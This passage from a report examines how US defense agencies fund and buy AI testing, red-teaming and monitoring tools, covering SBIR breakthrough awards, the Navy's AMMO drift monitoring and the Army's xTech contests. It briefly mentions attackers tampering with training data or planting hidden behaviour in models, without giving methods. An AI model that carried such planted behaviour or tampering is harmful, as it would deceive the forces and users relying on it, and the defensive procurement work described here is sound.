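- A program acquisition executive, or someone of higher rank in one of the department's buying organizations, must commit to including it in a program objective memorandum, the formal name for a military department's five-year spending plan.
- At least 20 percent of the match must be new DOD money from outside SBIR and STTR Phases I and II.

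A $10 million award therefore needs $10 million in matching funds, of which at least $2 million must come from such DOD sources. Investors or other government programs can supply the remaining $8 million. For the maximum award of $30 million, at least $6 million of the match must come from these DOD sources.

Published summaries of the law disagree on how much an agency can spend on these awards. The statute sets the limit at 0.5 percent of the agency's whole outside research budget, with the money coming out of its SBIR allocation. Since SBIR receives 3.2 percent of that budget, the new awards can take up almost a sixth of an agency's SBIR money. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) instead puts the limit at 0.5 percent of an agency's SBIR funds.

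Berkenstock puts DOD's SBIR awards at over $2 billion a year. Half a percent of that would be about $10 million, which is less than one breakthrough award of the maximum size. Under the statute's terms, however, DOD could spend about $310 million a year on breakthrough awards, enough for ten of that size.

The other disagreement is about eligibility for a breakthrough award. Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) says a prior Phase I or Phase II award is enough. The statute requires a prior Phase II award, as another law firm, Wiley Rein, reports in *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026). A firm that has completed only a Phase I feasibility study can receive a Phase III contract but not a breakthrough award.

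The budget commitment does not guarantee funding. An acquisition executive can promise to put a tool in the plan, but more senior officials can remove it before the plan is final, and Congress can decline to fund it. AFWERX said in April that it would require a written commitment that follow-on funding "is secured". That goes further than the statute, but nobody at DOD can secure money for a year for which Congress has not yet passed a budget.

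DOD is applying the same idea in Accelerated Research for Transition (ART), a program it launched the day the act became law. ART adds SBIR money to a Phase II project if a sponsoring DOD office contributes an equal amount. The sponsor must also sign an agreement that describes how it will buy the technology and fit it into its systems, and what that will cost. *SBIR/STTR Is Back and the Department of War Is Wasting No Time* (2026), an article by lawyers in Inside Government Contracts, suggests that DOD may use ART to carry out its breakthrough awards.

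ART will match money from DOD offices but not from prime contractors, according to the Department of War's *ART Program Overview*. This rule is awkward for small software firms. Even if the prime contractor that runs the command's systems were eager to hire the imaginary firm as a subcontractor, ART would not match the contractor's money.

### Could a five-person testing firm qualify?

The imaginary firm would fail at the first step, because the engineer paid for its trial with ordinary research money, not SBIR funds. If the trial had been part of a Phase II award, the list of forty weaknesses would help show that the tool works. But it might not satisfy the market-research rule, because the engineer never tried a rival's tool on the same assistant. Lawyers at Covington interpret this rule as requiring evidence that a technology solves a customer's problem better than existing alternatives.

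The amounts are also too large for a firm of this size. A $10 million award and its match would bring in $20 million over four years, or $5 million a year, which is five times what the firm pays in salaries. Raising $8 million from investors might mean selling them most of the company, which could make it ineligible for much of SBIR.

The act sets no minimum, so the firm could ask for $1 million. It would need $1 million in matching funds, including $200,000 from a DOD budget outside SBIR. The program office that maintains the AI assistant might well find the $200,000. But the firm would also need the same commitment as a company asking for $30 million, and it would have to come from an acquisition executive, who has little reason to spend time on so small a purchase. A TACFI award looks more realistic. The smallest one, with its match, comes to $750,000, which would pay the firm's salaries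 for nine months.

A firm with few employees can win a large contract. Pareto Frontier, which has fewer than ten, won its first Navy SBIR award in 2020 and a Phase III award of $10.5 million in September 2025. Its software protects radio signals from interference, and the Navy is paying to add it to a radio system that US forces already use widely. The Navy therefore had an office responsible for the radio and a practical reason to improve it without drilling holes in aircraft for more antennas. A red-teaming firm could try the same approach by selling its tool as an improvement to an AI system that already has a budget. It would probably need to take less than five years, though, because attacks on language models change far faster than that.

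The Navy also helps firms look for sponsors. Its transition program gives each participating Phase II firm a business consultant and a list of likely buyers. The Navy compared firms that joined between 2006 and 2017 with firms that didn't, and found that participants achieved 17 percent more commercialization on average, measured by Phase III results. Firms chose whether to join, so the more commercially minded ones may have been more likely to. Pareto Frontier's founders said the program came about a year too early for them, before they had results to show.

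### Proposal limits, foreign ties and training

From fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, each agency must limit how many proposals one firm can submit for Phase I, or for Phase II awards that skip Phase I. The agency can set the limit per year, per solicitation or per topic. Some legislators wanted a limit because they believed a few firms were collecting a large share of the awards and giving the government little in return.

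Neal warned that a yearly limit on proposals could put some firms out of business, since they usually have to submit seven or eight to win one or two awards. She added that senior DOD officials intended to set limits per topic. A per-topic limit would rarely affect a five-person AI testing firm, which lacks the staff and range of products to bid several times on the same topic.

Screening for foreign ties is more likely to cause the firm trouble. Agencies must check applicants against eight federal lists, including lists of Chinese military companies and of firms linked to forced labor in Xinjiang. They must also look at a firm's cybersecurity, patents, employees, foreign investors and technology licenses. An agency can reject a firm for any security risk it considers serious enough, and it decides how much to explain. A rejected firm may apply again in a later round.

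AI start-ups often have foreign-born researchers and international investors, so even a firm that would pass the review may face many questions. If a red-teaming firm uses a Chinese company's model to write its attacks, it may have to explain that, because the review covers licensing agreements with companies in countries of concern. The act lets a Phase II firm spend up to $50,000 per project on business and technical help, which now includes cybersecurity and checks for foreign involvement. This money could pay for a small part of the preparation for an authority to operate.

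The act requires training for contracting officers, which will cover Phase III agreements, data rights and how to make a sole-source award. This should help the engineer, whose contracting officer may never have made such an award. But a firm cannot itself apply for Phase III, according to AFWERX's *SBIR STTR Reauthorization Webinar QA* (2026), and even a trained officer cannot help it until the office that wants the technology has the money.

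Two less prominent instructions address this more directly. DOD must set up a way for small firms to reach the program and requirements offices that might buy from them. It must also make sure planners consider promising SBIR projects while drawing up budget requests. Neither requires an office to buy anything.

### Who can promise to buy a tool that finds faults?

*What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory was awarding research contracts again by June 2026. *New NASA Seed Funding Primes Small Businesses for Innovation* (Tabor, 2026) reports that NASA announced a new group of small-business awards in November. At the start of December AFWERX was advertising strategic breakthrough awards and listing their terms, but no agency appeared to have named a recipient. The argument over whether these awards should require a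 committed buyer therefore rests on older programs and common sense.

Dolan argues in *What the DoW’s Accelerated Research for Transition (ART) Program* that every bridge program that works requires a commitment from someone outside SBIR. He thinks the transition agreement and the budget-plan commitment make ART more rigorous. The argument is persuasive for large awards. DOD could fund four or five ordinary prototypes for the price of one $10 million award, and spending that much on a tool no office has planned to buy would repeat the engineer's mistake on a far larger scale. An office that has committed money also has a reason to give the firm realistic systems to test.

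The drawback is that an office can plan only for needs it already recognizes, and the imaginary command's planners had not foreseen attacks on language models. The act lets agencies favor technologies that offer new alternatives to existing programs, but at DOD the firm needs a promise from the part of the department that runs those programs.

AI testing tools have an additional problem, because they are meant to find faults in something the sponsor may be responsible for. The office that maintains the AI assistant has the best reason to fix its weaknesses, but it might prefer a tool that finds fewer, since a long list could delay its work and embarrass its managers. An independent test office would be a better judge of the tool, but its director probably could not make the required commitment, which has to come from an acquisition organization. Congress could fix this fairly easily by letting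 a senior testing official with a budget to buy the tool make the commitment too.

The sponsor rule does less harm as long as firms without a buyer can still win ordinary Phase I and Phase II awards. Congress left those open, although the Air Force asks for a signed memorandum from a customer if a firm wants to skip Phase I. The new awards compete with the old ones for money. If DOD spent the full $310 million a year on breakthrough awards, it could fund more than 140 fewer Phase II awards of the ordinary maximum size, including some that might have gone to tools for risks no office had yet budgeted for.

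## Project AMMO: monitoring tools for the Navy's mine-detection AI

The Navy's mine hunters had a strong reason to want a tool that finds faults in their AI, because they can lose a ship if a model mistakes a mine for a fish trap. In a program called Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), they took monitoring software from an open call in 2022 through a trial to a purchase in 2025 and a potentially much larger one in 2026. The Navy bought the software both times from one company, Domino Data Lab, in a package with tools that speed up changes to the AI.

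### Models that fail over an unfamiliar seabed

The Navy uses underwater drones to scan the sea floor with sonar. Sailors used to check the scans by eye to tell explosives from harmless objects such as fish traps. By 2024, AI models loaded onto the drones did most of this work, according to officials at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) who spoke to Bloomberg. But a model that works over sand may do badly over rock or debris, and an enemy can lay a type of mine that the model wasn't trained on.

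The remedy is to retrain the model on new images and load the new version onto the drones, a process that used to take up to six months. Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) attributes the delay to the Navy updating the drones' software only when it serviced their hardware. Crews had to take a drone out of the sea to change its model, but now they can send it the new model when it surfaces.

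The slow updates left the Navy with two problems. It might not notice that a model was failing in new waters, and if it did notice, it could do little about the failure for months. Monitoring solves the first problem but doesn't shorten the wait for a fix.

### What the five firms supplied

DIU chose five companies to build a machine learning operations pipeline, a chain of tools for training, releasing and maintaining models. Other developers wrote the mine-detection models. They included Northrop Grumman, the marine software firm SeeByte and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, according to ExecutiveBiz.

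- Domino Data Lab supplied the platform on which the developers worked, and connected the other four firms' products to it.
- Weights & Biases supplied tools for preparing data and for recording which version of the data produced which version of a model.
- Fiddler AI supplied software that monitors the images reaching a model and helps explain the model's decisions.
- Arize AI sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI. That is presumably what it supplied, though neither the company nor the Navy seems to have described its part in any detail.
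- Latent AI supplied software that compresses a model so that it can run on a drone's small, low-power computer.

Fiddler's product is the clearest example of a monitoring tool. According to Fiddler AI, the software monitors "embeddings" for drift. These are lists of numbers that summarize images, with similar images getting similar lists. When the lists for new images move away from those for the training images, the software alerts the developers. They can then use a map that groups images by similarity to find the ones unlike any in the training data.

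This method works without knowing the right answers, which is especially useful underwater, where checking whether an object is a mine may mean sending a diver. But a change in the images only suggests that the model may be making mistakes. The model may still work well on a new seabed, and it may miss a mine on a familiar one without the monitor detecting anything unusual.

The explanation tool then helps developers work out why the model made a particular mistake. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* gives the example of sonar images of aircraft that a model had labeled as ships. Weights & Biases' software keeps records that could help a developer trace such an error to the data behind it, although record-keeping is not itself monitoring.

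The problem statement in the Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI — AMMO* lists monitoring after deployment alongside retrieving data from the field, rapid retraining and fitting models to particular hardware. So the unit was deliberately looking for monitoring tools, and vendors didn't have to persuade it to add them.

### An open call, then a prototype agreement

DIU and the Navy published their call on May 31, 2022, using a process called a commercial solutions opening. The buyer describes a problem without specifying the product that should solve it, so it doesn't need to know in advance that it needs, for example, drift monitoring of image embeddings. Firms reply with a short brief, the most promising ones present their ideas, and the buyer negotiates with those it likes. This is much less work for a small firm than a conventional bid.

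The call drew 30 proposals. By the fall, DIU had signed a separate prototype agreement with each of the five winners, and it reported a ceiling of $7.5 million for the contracts. If that was the combined limit, it averaged $1.5 million per firm, less than the largest ordinary SBIR Phase II award.

These were other transaction agreements under section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code, which let a firm negotiate terms such as intellectual property rights much as it would with a commercial customer. DOD can generally use them when a firm that does little conventional defense work plays a significant part in the project, a condition most AI start-ups meet.

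A prototype agreement can provide for follow-on production. DOD may then buy from the same participants without a new competition if it chose them competitively and they completed the prototype successfully. In 2018, GAO upheld Oracle's protest against a cloud-computing agreement worth up to $950 million that the Army had awarded to REAN Cloud after a DIU prototype. One reason was that REAN had not finished the prototype.

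Follow-on production awards and SBIR Phase III awards both rely on an earlier competition instead of a new one. The earlier competition is a better substitute for follow-on production, because large companies can enter it and the buyer sees a working product before spending large sums. Follow-on production also carries a narrower right to skip a new competition, because it requires a completed prototype, whereas a feasibility study is enough for Phase III.

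AI companies appear to like such agreements. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed business leaders at AI firms that varied in size, age, location and defense experience, then interviewed some of them about their reasons. The leaders saw DOD as an attractive customer despite its contracting process. They preferred quick, negotiable contracts that let them revise the product during development, rather than contracts with fixed requirements and rules not found in commercial business. Bowne concludes that other transaction agreements are the best existing way to offer such contracts, and recommends that Congress broaden DOD's authority to use them.

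The study is a doctoral thesis in law, completed in February 2023 and released online in October 2025, so its evidence predates most of the current market in language models and their testing. It measures what firms think of contracts, but not whether firms with the contracts they prefer are more likely to sell anything. Bowne also recommends that the government study how DOD's budget system affects AI firms, which suggests that he doesn't see contract law as the whole problem. He was serving in the US military when he did the research, which may have affected how candid some participants were.

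### What the trial measured

In the fall of 2023 the Navy tried the tools at an Integrated Battle Problem, a fleet exercise for testing new technology. The team collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent them back to the operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* attributes the best-known result, a 97 percent cut in update time, to this demonstration. The figure therefore didn't begin as a vendor's sales claim, though vendors have repeated it ever since. The published times vary:

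| Who gave the figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Navy and DIU, 2023 exercise | Six months to update a model | A few days |
| DIU's project leader, 2024 | Six months to deploy a model | Less than a week |
| Domino, June 2024 | Six months to deploy, 12 to retrain | Two weeks for each |
| Latent AI, April 2025 | Months to update a model | Days, an 18-fold improvement |
| Domino, August 2026 | Six months to deploy, 12 to retrain | Six days for each |

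The two-week figures come from Domino Data Lab's (2024) announcement of its successful trial. Cutting the time from six months to two weeks is a reduction of about 92 percent, and cutting it to six days is a reduction of about 97 percent. The process may have improved between 2024 and 2026, or the companies may have measured different things. Either way, the Navy got a very large reduction.

A more important limitation is that all these figures measure speed. Neither the Navy nor the firms appear to have published how many mines the models missed, or how many harmless objects they reported as mines, before and after the change. The Navy has an obvious reason to keep those numbers from anyone laying mines, but without them outsiders can't tell how much the monitoring improved the models or how often it raised false alarms.

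Alex Campbell, who leads DIU's work with the Navy, told Bloomberg that the technology had helped halve the time needed to search the sea floor, with missions two days shorter and using ten fewer sailors. Much of that gain must come from the detection models, which save sailors from looking through the images and which the five firms didn't write. Commodore Shaun Lieb, whose task force took part in the work, came closest to giving a Navy judgment on the monitoring. In a press release from Weights & Biases (2024), he said sailors could update the models quickly "while simultaneously remaining confident in their performance."

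The trial also tested whether the software could run where the Navy would use it. Fiddler and Weights & Biases both say they installed their products in a secure government section of Amazon's cloud and passed three phases of acceptance tests, which covered what the software did, how secure it was and whether the Navy could deploy it automatically. The imaginary red-teaming firm ran its trial on an isolated network and still had to do all of this. Passing the tests doesn't give a product an authority to operate, but it should produce much of the evidence that the official who grants one wants.

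All five firms had deployed their parts of the pipeline by April 2024, according to Verdict (2024). In June, DIU announced "success memos" for all five, confirming in writing that each had completed its prototype and so met the second legal condition for a production award. Verdict reported that the firms were already in the process of receiving production contracts.

### A sponsor with a problem, and a fund with the money

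The transition sponsor was the Navy's Expeditionary Missions program office (PMS 408), whose work includes disposing of underwater explosives. The office had struggled to monitor and improve its models once they were on the drones, and joined with DIU to look for commercial products. DIU helped the Navy choose among the 30 proposals. Commander Eli Ford, a senior manager in the office, publicly backed the results, saying they had put "an enduring capability" in sailors' hands.

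PMS 408 was therefore much more useful to the five firms than the friendly engineer was to the imaginary firm. It was responsible for the equipment, had people who would use the tools, and had a reason to want them before the trial began. But it didn't pay for the first purchase from its own budget.

That money came from Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT), a DOD fund that Congress created to pay for early production purchases until the buyer's own budget can cover them. Domino announced a $16.5 million APFIT award in April 2025, evidently for the same deal the Navy had signed in March, nine months after the success memos. Even on the most favorable timetable, the imaginary firm would have waited 17 months for money from the regular budget.

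APFIT awards generally start at $10 million, so the fund is of little direct use to a firm selling a $200,000 subscription. It could help if a larger company included the subscription in a bigger package, as happened here.

### Four firms behind one contract

DIU had dealt with each firm directly during the trial, but the Navy dealt only with Domino for the purchase. In November 2024 the Navy gave notice that it intended to hire Domino, without competition, to buy and install the AMMO tools in government cloud systems (HigherGov, *Notice of intent to sole source award to Domino Data Lab Inc*). It gave any rival 15 days, until Thanksgiving, to show that it could do the job.

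The one-year contract that followed was worth $16,536,422, according to the DOD announcement reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. It covered software licenses and the work of integrating them. Washington Headquarters Services, which handles central DOD funds, provided all the money from a mix of procurement and research funds.

The Navy relied on an ordinary exception to competition, for cases where only one responsible supplier can meet the need. Surprisingly, it didn't cite its right to buy follow-on production from firms that had completed a prototype. Nor did it explain in its notice why Domino was the only suitable supplier. Perhaps the Navy wanted one company to be responsible for the whole system, and found this simpler than turning five prototype agreements into one production deal. Joel Meyer, who runs Domino's public-sector business,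 made a similar case for his company in Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*. Without Domino, he said, users would have to work with several tools, each with its own login and way of reaching the data.

The other four firms stayed in the project under Domino. Domino Data Lab's *Domino Secures APFIT Award for Advanced AI* (2025) describes the company as the prime vendor, managing "four specialized vendors" from the trial, and Fiddler AI's *Fiddler is Selected for DoD’s APFIT Award to Accelerate Mission-Critical AI* describes the same arrangement. According to Latent AI (2025), the award divided the money evenly among the five companies, which would be about $3.3 million each. That is a lot of money for Latent AI, which has an estimated 25 employees or fewer. No single share would have reached $10 million, which may be another reason for combining them.

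This arrangement saves a specialist firm from running a large government contract, but makes it dependent on a company that may compete with it. Domino advertises "built-in observability", meaning its own platform has monitoring features. It could eventually decide that these are good enough and stop licensing a specialist's product. The Navy could prevent this by naming the monitoring product in the contract, or by setting a detection standard that a weaker product would fail.

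### A contract worth up to $99.7 million

The Navy awarded Domino the next contract on April 22, 2026, during the war with Iran. The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026) lists $16,596,632 for one year, with four further one-year options. The total reaches $99,745,337 only if the Navy takes up all four, extending the work to April 2031. The first year is worth almost exactly the same as the 2025 contract, and the option years average about $20.8 million each. The Navy must decide on the first option by the spring of 2027.

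*US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Military Times, links the contract to clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, said drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. He was describing what the Navy could do, and the story includes no evidence that it had used the software that way in the strait. A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment.

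The award is a "follow-on contract", as Domino calls it, only in the everyday sense. DOD says the Navy made the award through full and open competition on the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, so it wasn't the kind of production award that needs no new competition. Tradewinds is an online catalog of short pitch videos for AI and data products. DOD assesses each video, and a firm that passes becomes "awardable", so DOD offices can buy from it quickly. CALIBRE's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace (TSM)*, a page by a contractor with a product in the catalog, describes the videos as "post-competition". If that is right, much of the competition may have been DOD's assessment of Domino's video in 2024, with no comparison of rival products for this job. DOD gave the number of offers for several other competitive awards announced on the same day, but not for Domino's.

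Fiddler was also awardable on Tradewinds by the time of its success memo, so a monitoring firm can get into the catalog on its own. Tradewinds reports more than $200 million in contracts through the marketplace in fiscal year 2024, with 88 percent going to nontraditional vendors. That category includes start-ups but also large commercial companies that rarely work for the military.

The published details of the 2026 contract don't show whether the four other firms are still involved. DOD's announcement and the Reuters story name only Domino. In August Domino described its past role in connecting four commercial technologies, but didn't say whether it was still paying for them. The Navy is still buying some kind of monitoring. According to Reuters, the software lets it see how well detection models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections. The public record doesn't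 show whether the Navy uses Fiddler's or Arize's product for this, or Domino's own.

The first-year funds don't expire at the end of the fiscal year, so they are probably not the annual operating money that pays for most of the AI software military commands use. That is a hopeful sign for whoever gets the money, but nothing in the announcement shows that the tools have a lasting place in the Navy's five-year plan.

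### Would the Navy have bought the monitoring alone?

The Navy probably would not have bought monitoring tools in this way, or for this much, without the promise of faster model updates. Robinson's pitch to Reuters was about fielding AI "at a speed required for contested waters", and officials and vendors most often quote the 97 percent figure. It would be hard to make a similar pitch for an alert that a drone's images no longer resembled the training data if a new model was still six months away.

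The Navy's measure of success could make this worse. According to Domino, the Navy's July 2026 data and AI strategy uses "mean time to effect", the time it takes to turn raw sensor data into a result in an operation. Monitoring can improve this measure if it helps developers learn early what to fix. A test that keeps a bad model from being used at sea would lengthen the measured time, even though the Navy would be better off.

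Quick updates are dangerous without some way of catching bad ones, and DIU included monitoring in the problem it set out to solve. PMS 408 also had an unusually strong incentive to find faults, because its own people may be in the water when a model misses a mine. An office that runs a chatbot for summarizing reports has much less to lose from an undetected fault. The developers who got AMMO's alerts also fixed the models, so the project is better evidence for selling monitoring as part of a repair service than for selling an independent verdict on whether a system is fit to use.

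Faster updates could still create demand for independent testing. Experts can check each model by hand if a team releases two a year, but a team that releases one every six days has about 60 a year to check. Retraining on new mines can also make a model worse at recognizing old ones. A small firm could offer an automatic test that runs every new model against a secret set of old and new mines before the drones receive it. The imaginary red-teaming firm might do something similar, with a tool that attacks each new version of the command's AI assistant overnight. The program office would then be buying the ability to update the assistant often without breaking it, which is easier to put in a budget request than a list of forty flaws.

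AMMO's monitoring firms were larger than that one, though. Fiddler had taken money in 2019 from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring corporate computer systems, agreed in August 2026 to buy Arize for $915 million (Fortune, 2026). Firms with investors and commercial customers could survive the nearly three years between DIU's call and the Navy's first purchase. A firm with five employees and no other customers would have spent close to $3 million on salaries by then, about twice the average prototype agreement if DIU's ceiling covered all five firms.

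## The Army's prize competitions for AI testing and security tools

The Army tried to find customers for small AI testing firms before giving the firms contracts. In 2023 and 2024 it held prize competitions whose winners could apply for Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) money, and it wrote topics with Project Linchpin, its program for building and checking AI models. At least four firms won contracts for testing or risk-management tools through one of these competitions. But before two of the four had announced their awards, the Army said it would fold Linchpin into another program. The Army doesn't appear to have bought any of the tools for regular use.

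### Only winners could apply

The Army's xTech program has run prize competitions since 2018. Winners get cash, advice from Army officials and sometimes a chance at a contract. The contracts usually come from the Army's SBIR program, which awards more than $350 million a year, according to *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline* (Volkwine, 2024).

In xTechPrime, launched in spring 2023, small firms teamed up with larger companies that could build their technology into military systems. The Army received 377 submissions and chose 15 winners, Inside Defense reported. Each got $40,000 and could propose a prototype contract worth up to $2 million. The two winners on the Linchpin topic were Latent AI, which also worked on the Navy's mine-detection project, and Enveil, which sells privacy technology. Their contracts totaled almost $4 million. Neither firm's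 main product was an AI evaluation tool.

The two xTechScalable AI contests, which the Army announced in December 2023 and March 2024, came closer to testing. The U.S. Army's *xTechScalable AI Component-Specific Proposal Instructions* (2024) limited SBIR proposals on the topic to winners of the prize contest, and the second contest had the same rule. A firm that lost the contest therefore also lost its chance to qualify for Phase III contracts, at least on that topic.

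ARiA, a losing firm, protested to GAO, and the Army replied that GAO had no authority over a contest that awarded only cash. GAO's *ARiA* (2024) rejected this argument because the early rounds also decided who could compete for a contract. The Small Business Administration compared those rounds to the stage of an ordinary procurement in which an agency drops the weaker bids. ARiA still lost because it waited until after the deadline for entries to object that the scoring software produced random ratings, and it never explained why its paper deserved a better score.

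In the first round, the Army's judges scored short papers on criteria such as potential impact, the viability of the technology and the company, and writing quality. When winners submitted full SBIR proposals, the Army assessed each one separately rather than ranking them. Finalists in the second contest gave live demonstrations, but nothing the Army has published suggests that it ran rival tools on the same AI model. If the Army later buys one of these tools without a new competition, it will be relying on a contest that may not have measured which tool finds the most faults.

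### From stopping attacks to testing models

Young Bang, the principal deputy to the Army's acquisition chief, asked for the first contest in late 2023. The Army was worried about models trained on data of unknown origin. An attacker could tamper with that data, or plant a hidden behavior in a model, without ever breaking into a military network. The Army wanted defenses against every kind of attack, which is a great deal to ask while attackers keep inventing new ones. It gave priority to proposals on five needs:

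- testing how well security systems protect AI models
- checking that training data is accurate and that nobody has tampered with it
- monitoring models continuously during development
- making code, data and labels easier to inspect
- tracking what happens inside each part of a training pipeline

The U.S. Army's *xTechScalable AI 2 Component-Specific Proposal Instructions* (2024) lists three topics for the second contest. The first was risk management. The Army wanted automatic tools that could identify and measure a model's risks and propose ways to reduce them, including for "black box" models whose inner workings the Army can't inspect. The tools had to work with photographs, radar images, radio signals and language models. The Army also wanted benchmarks for military tasks and a record of how a model's behavior changes when developers fine-tune it.

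The second topic was testing and evaluation. The Army asked for tools to detect training data that no longer matches current conditions, check the labels on that data, and measure how well a model handles noisy or extreme inputs. It also wanted tools to measure how much computing power a model uses and check whether the model leaks sensitive information. The Army warned applicants that their products would have to work at several classification levels and meet the strict rules for an authority to operate. In the example of the five-person firm, nobody had raised these problems before the trial.

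The third topic was software that groups enemy vehicles on a crowded map, which has nothing to do with testing AI. Judging by the product descriptions in *Accelerating the Army's AI Strategy* (Volkwine and Lusher, 2024), six of the 16 firms that reached the later rounds worked on battlefield maps and planning. The other ten mostly tested, monitored or documented AI models, though a few focused on protecting data.

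The imaginary red-teaming firm could plausibly have entered either contest. Its trial with the engineer could have helped it skip Phase I, because the first contest required evidence of feasibility from work that SBIR had not funded.

But neither topic promised a purchase. The Army said that in Phase III, firms would bring their products to technology readiness level 6 or 7, and soldiers would try them in the field. The imaginary firm's tool had already reached about that level without being bought.

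### From more than 200 applications to at least four contracts

The first contest drew 133 valid papers. Eight firms advanced to the second round with $10,000 each, and at most four could go on to propose a prototype contract of up to $2 million. The Army doesn't appear to have published a list of the contracts that resulted.

The second contest drew more than 200 applications. Comanse (2024), in *xTech Scalable AI 2 Competition*, reports that 16 firms each won $10,000 and then met Bang by video, and that he chose 12 finalists. The finalists collected their awards in October 2024 at the Army's main annual conference in Washington. Protopia AI, whose software protects sensitive data while an AI system uses it, won first place and $100,000. All 12 had until November 19 to apply for either a Phase I contract of up to $250,000 for six months or a prototype contract of up to $2 million for 18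 months.

At least four of the 12 received prototype contracts, according to two HigherGov contract records (*W5170125CA190* and *W5170125CA288*) and announcements by Dynamo AI (2025) and Striveworks.

| Firm | What its tool does | Date | Time since proposals were due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Lists a model's components and checks them for weaknesses | Contract in July 2025 | About 8 months |
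| Credo AI | Tracks risks and compliance across AI systems | Contract in September 2025 | About 10 months |
| Dynamo AI | Tests generative AI for weaknesses and adds safeguards | Announced in December 2025 | Almost 13 months |
| Striveworks | Measures and ranks the performance of models | Announced in January 2026 | More than 13 months |

Other finalists may have received contracts without publicizing them, and no Phase I awards are publicly known. If only these four did, about one applicant in 50 got a contract.

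These four contracts took longer than the Army had promised. Douglas Bush, then its acquisition chief, told reporters that the Army had cut the time to award a small-business contract from "200-plus days" to about 30. The fastest of the four came at least 224 days after the deadline, though Bush may have been counting from the day the Army picked a proposal. The Army had also promised to notify firms within 90 days. If it did, Trail of Bits then waited more than four months for its contract.

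No Phase III purchase of any of these tools appears to be public. One would be early, since Trail of Bits' contract runs until January 2027 and Credo AI's until March, but a buyer can make a Phase III purchase before Phase II ends.

The contests did coincide with one Phase III purchase, which was for the software used to score them. In January 2026 the Army ordered up to $1.5 million of further work from Valid Evaluation without competition, according to HigherGov's *47QFCA19D0008-47QFCA26F0005*. The xTech program had used the company's scoring tool in 30 competitions since 2019. The program's staff needed the tool to do their own jobs and would need it again for the next contest. When the testing firms entered, none of them had a customer that relied on its product in this way.

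### Striveworks waits almost 22 months

Striveworks, a company in Austin, Texas, entered the second contest with Valor, a tool that stores AI models' test results so that users can compare them. The company announced its contract on January 8, 2026, almost 22 months after the Army launched the contest and almost 15 months after the award ceremony. It didn't disclose the contract's value or signing date, so the actual wait may have been shorter. The SBIR program's lapse that winter doesn't rule out a January signing, because the Army signed at least one other prize-linked prototype contract that month, according to HigherGov.

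Under the contract, Striveworks will connect its testing service to Army systems. The service compares models in real time and uses metadata, the information attached to each piece of data, to look for hidden weaknesses. For example, if a model does well overall but badly on photographs taken at dusk, the time attached to each photograph could reveal the pattern. At least three other firms won contracts from the same contest, though Striveworks calls itself the Army's testing "provider of choice".

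The hypothetical five-person firm would have spent about $1.8 million on salaries over 22 months, nearly as much as the largest contract on offer. The $10,000 prize would have covered less than four days of those salaries.

Striveworks also had Army business for its main product, a platform for building and running AI models, separate from its testing tool. In July 2025, according to a release on Business Wire, the Army chose the platform for a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, its new network for bringing together the data that commanders use for artillery, logistics and airspace. This gave Striveworks a customer in the program that was about to absorb its original sponsor. In May 2026 it won a deal to bring the platform to a second division, Defense Daily reported.

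Selling both a testing service and a platform has a drawback. Striveworks says the Army can use the service separately or inside the platform. If the Army uses it inside the platform, the company could end up grading models that run on its own product, and a poor grade might reflect badly on the platform as well as the model.

### The sponsor changes its name

Project Linchpin belonged to the Army office that buys intelligence and sensor systems. Its product lead, Bharat Patel, told Volkwine that the project was taking on infrastructure, standards, governance and process, including testing and a framework for AI risk. Small firms were supposed to supply parts of this.

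SBIR paid for most of the firms' work. The Army's SBIR program put nearly $10 million into five small businesses aligned with Linchpin in fiscal year 2024 and expected to award $45 million for Linchpin in 2025, according to Volkwine and Lusher, Booz Allen Hamilton contractors who supported the program. Linchpin could therefore be the future customer without yet spending much of its own money on these firms. It was only partly a transition sponsor, because it needed the tools but had made no public commitment to pay for them after the prototypes.

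The Army intended to address this. According to AFCEA, Army acquisition leaders began a 500-day AI plan in mid-2024 to prepare for the budget cycle and write requirements for AI products. If they started when the previous stage finished in June, the 500 days ended around November 2025.

In October 2025 Brigadier General Kevin Chaney, who had recently taken over the intelligence and sensors office, said Linchpin would "probably get rebranded" as "AI and ML tools". Minadeo (2025) reported in *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* that the Army would also consolidate Linchpin under the new command network. Chaney said he didn't see the Army "walking away from that capability".

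The transition was hard to follow from outside. In November, *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (European Security & Defence, 2025) still described Linchpin as a current project. Striveworks' January announcement mentioned the intelligence and sensors office, which had been renamed by then, but not Linchpin. According to HigherGov, a contract that Mobius Logic won in June 2025 for work on trust in language models lists Linchpin's goals among its reasons and runs until mid-2027.

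The Army doesn't seem to have said which office now runs Linchpin's testing work or how much money it has. In July 2026 the Army declared the new network ready to expand across the force, though the following month GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) called for better information on its schedule and cost. Anduril now leads work on the network's shared data system, with Palantir and Raft as partners (U.S. Army, 2026). The testing work may therefore have moved to a program with more money and more users, but a small firm would probably have to fit its tool into systems run by much larger companies.

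### What a small firm loses when its sponsor is reorganized

A reorganization doesn't cancel a Phase II contract or the firm's right to Phase III awards. The risk is that nobody will request the Phase III money in time afterward.

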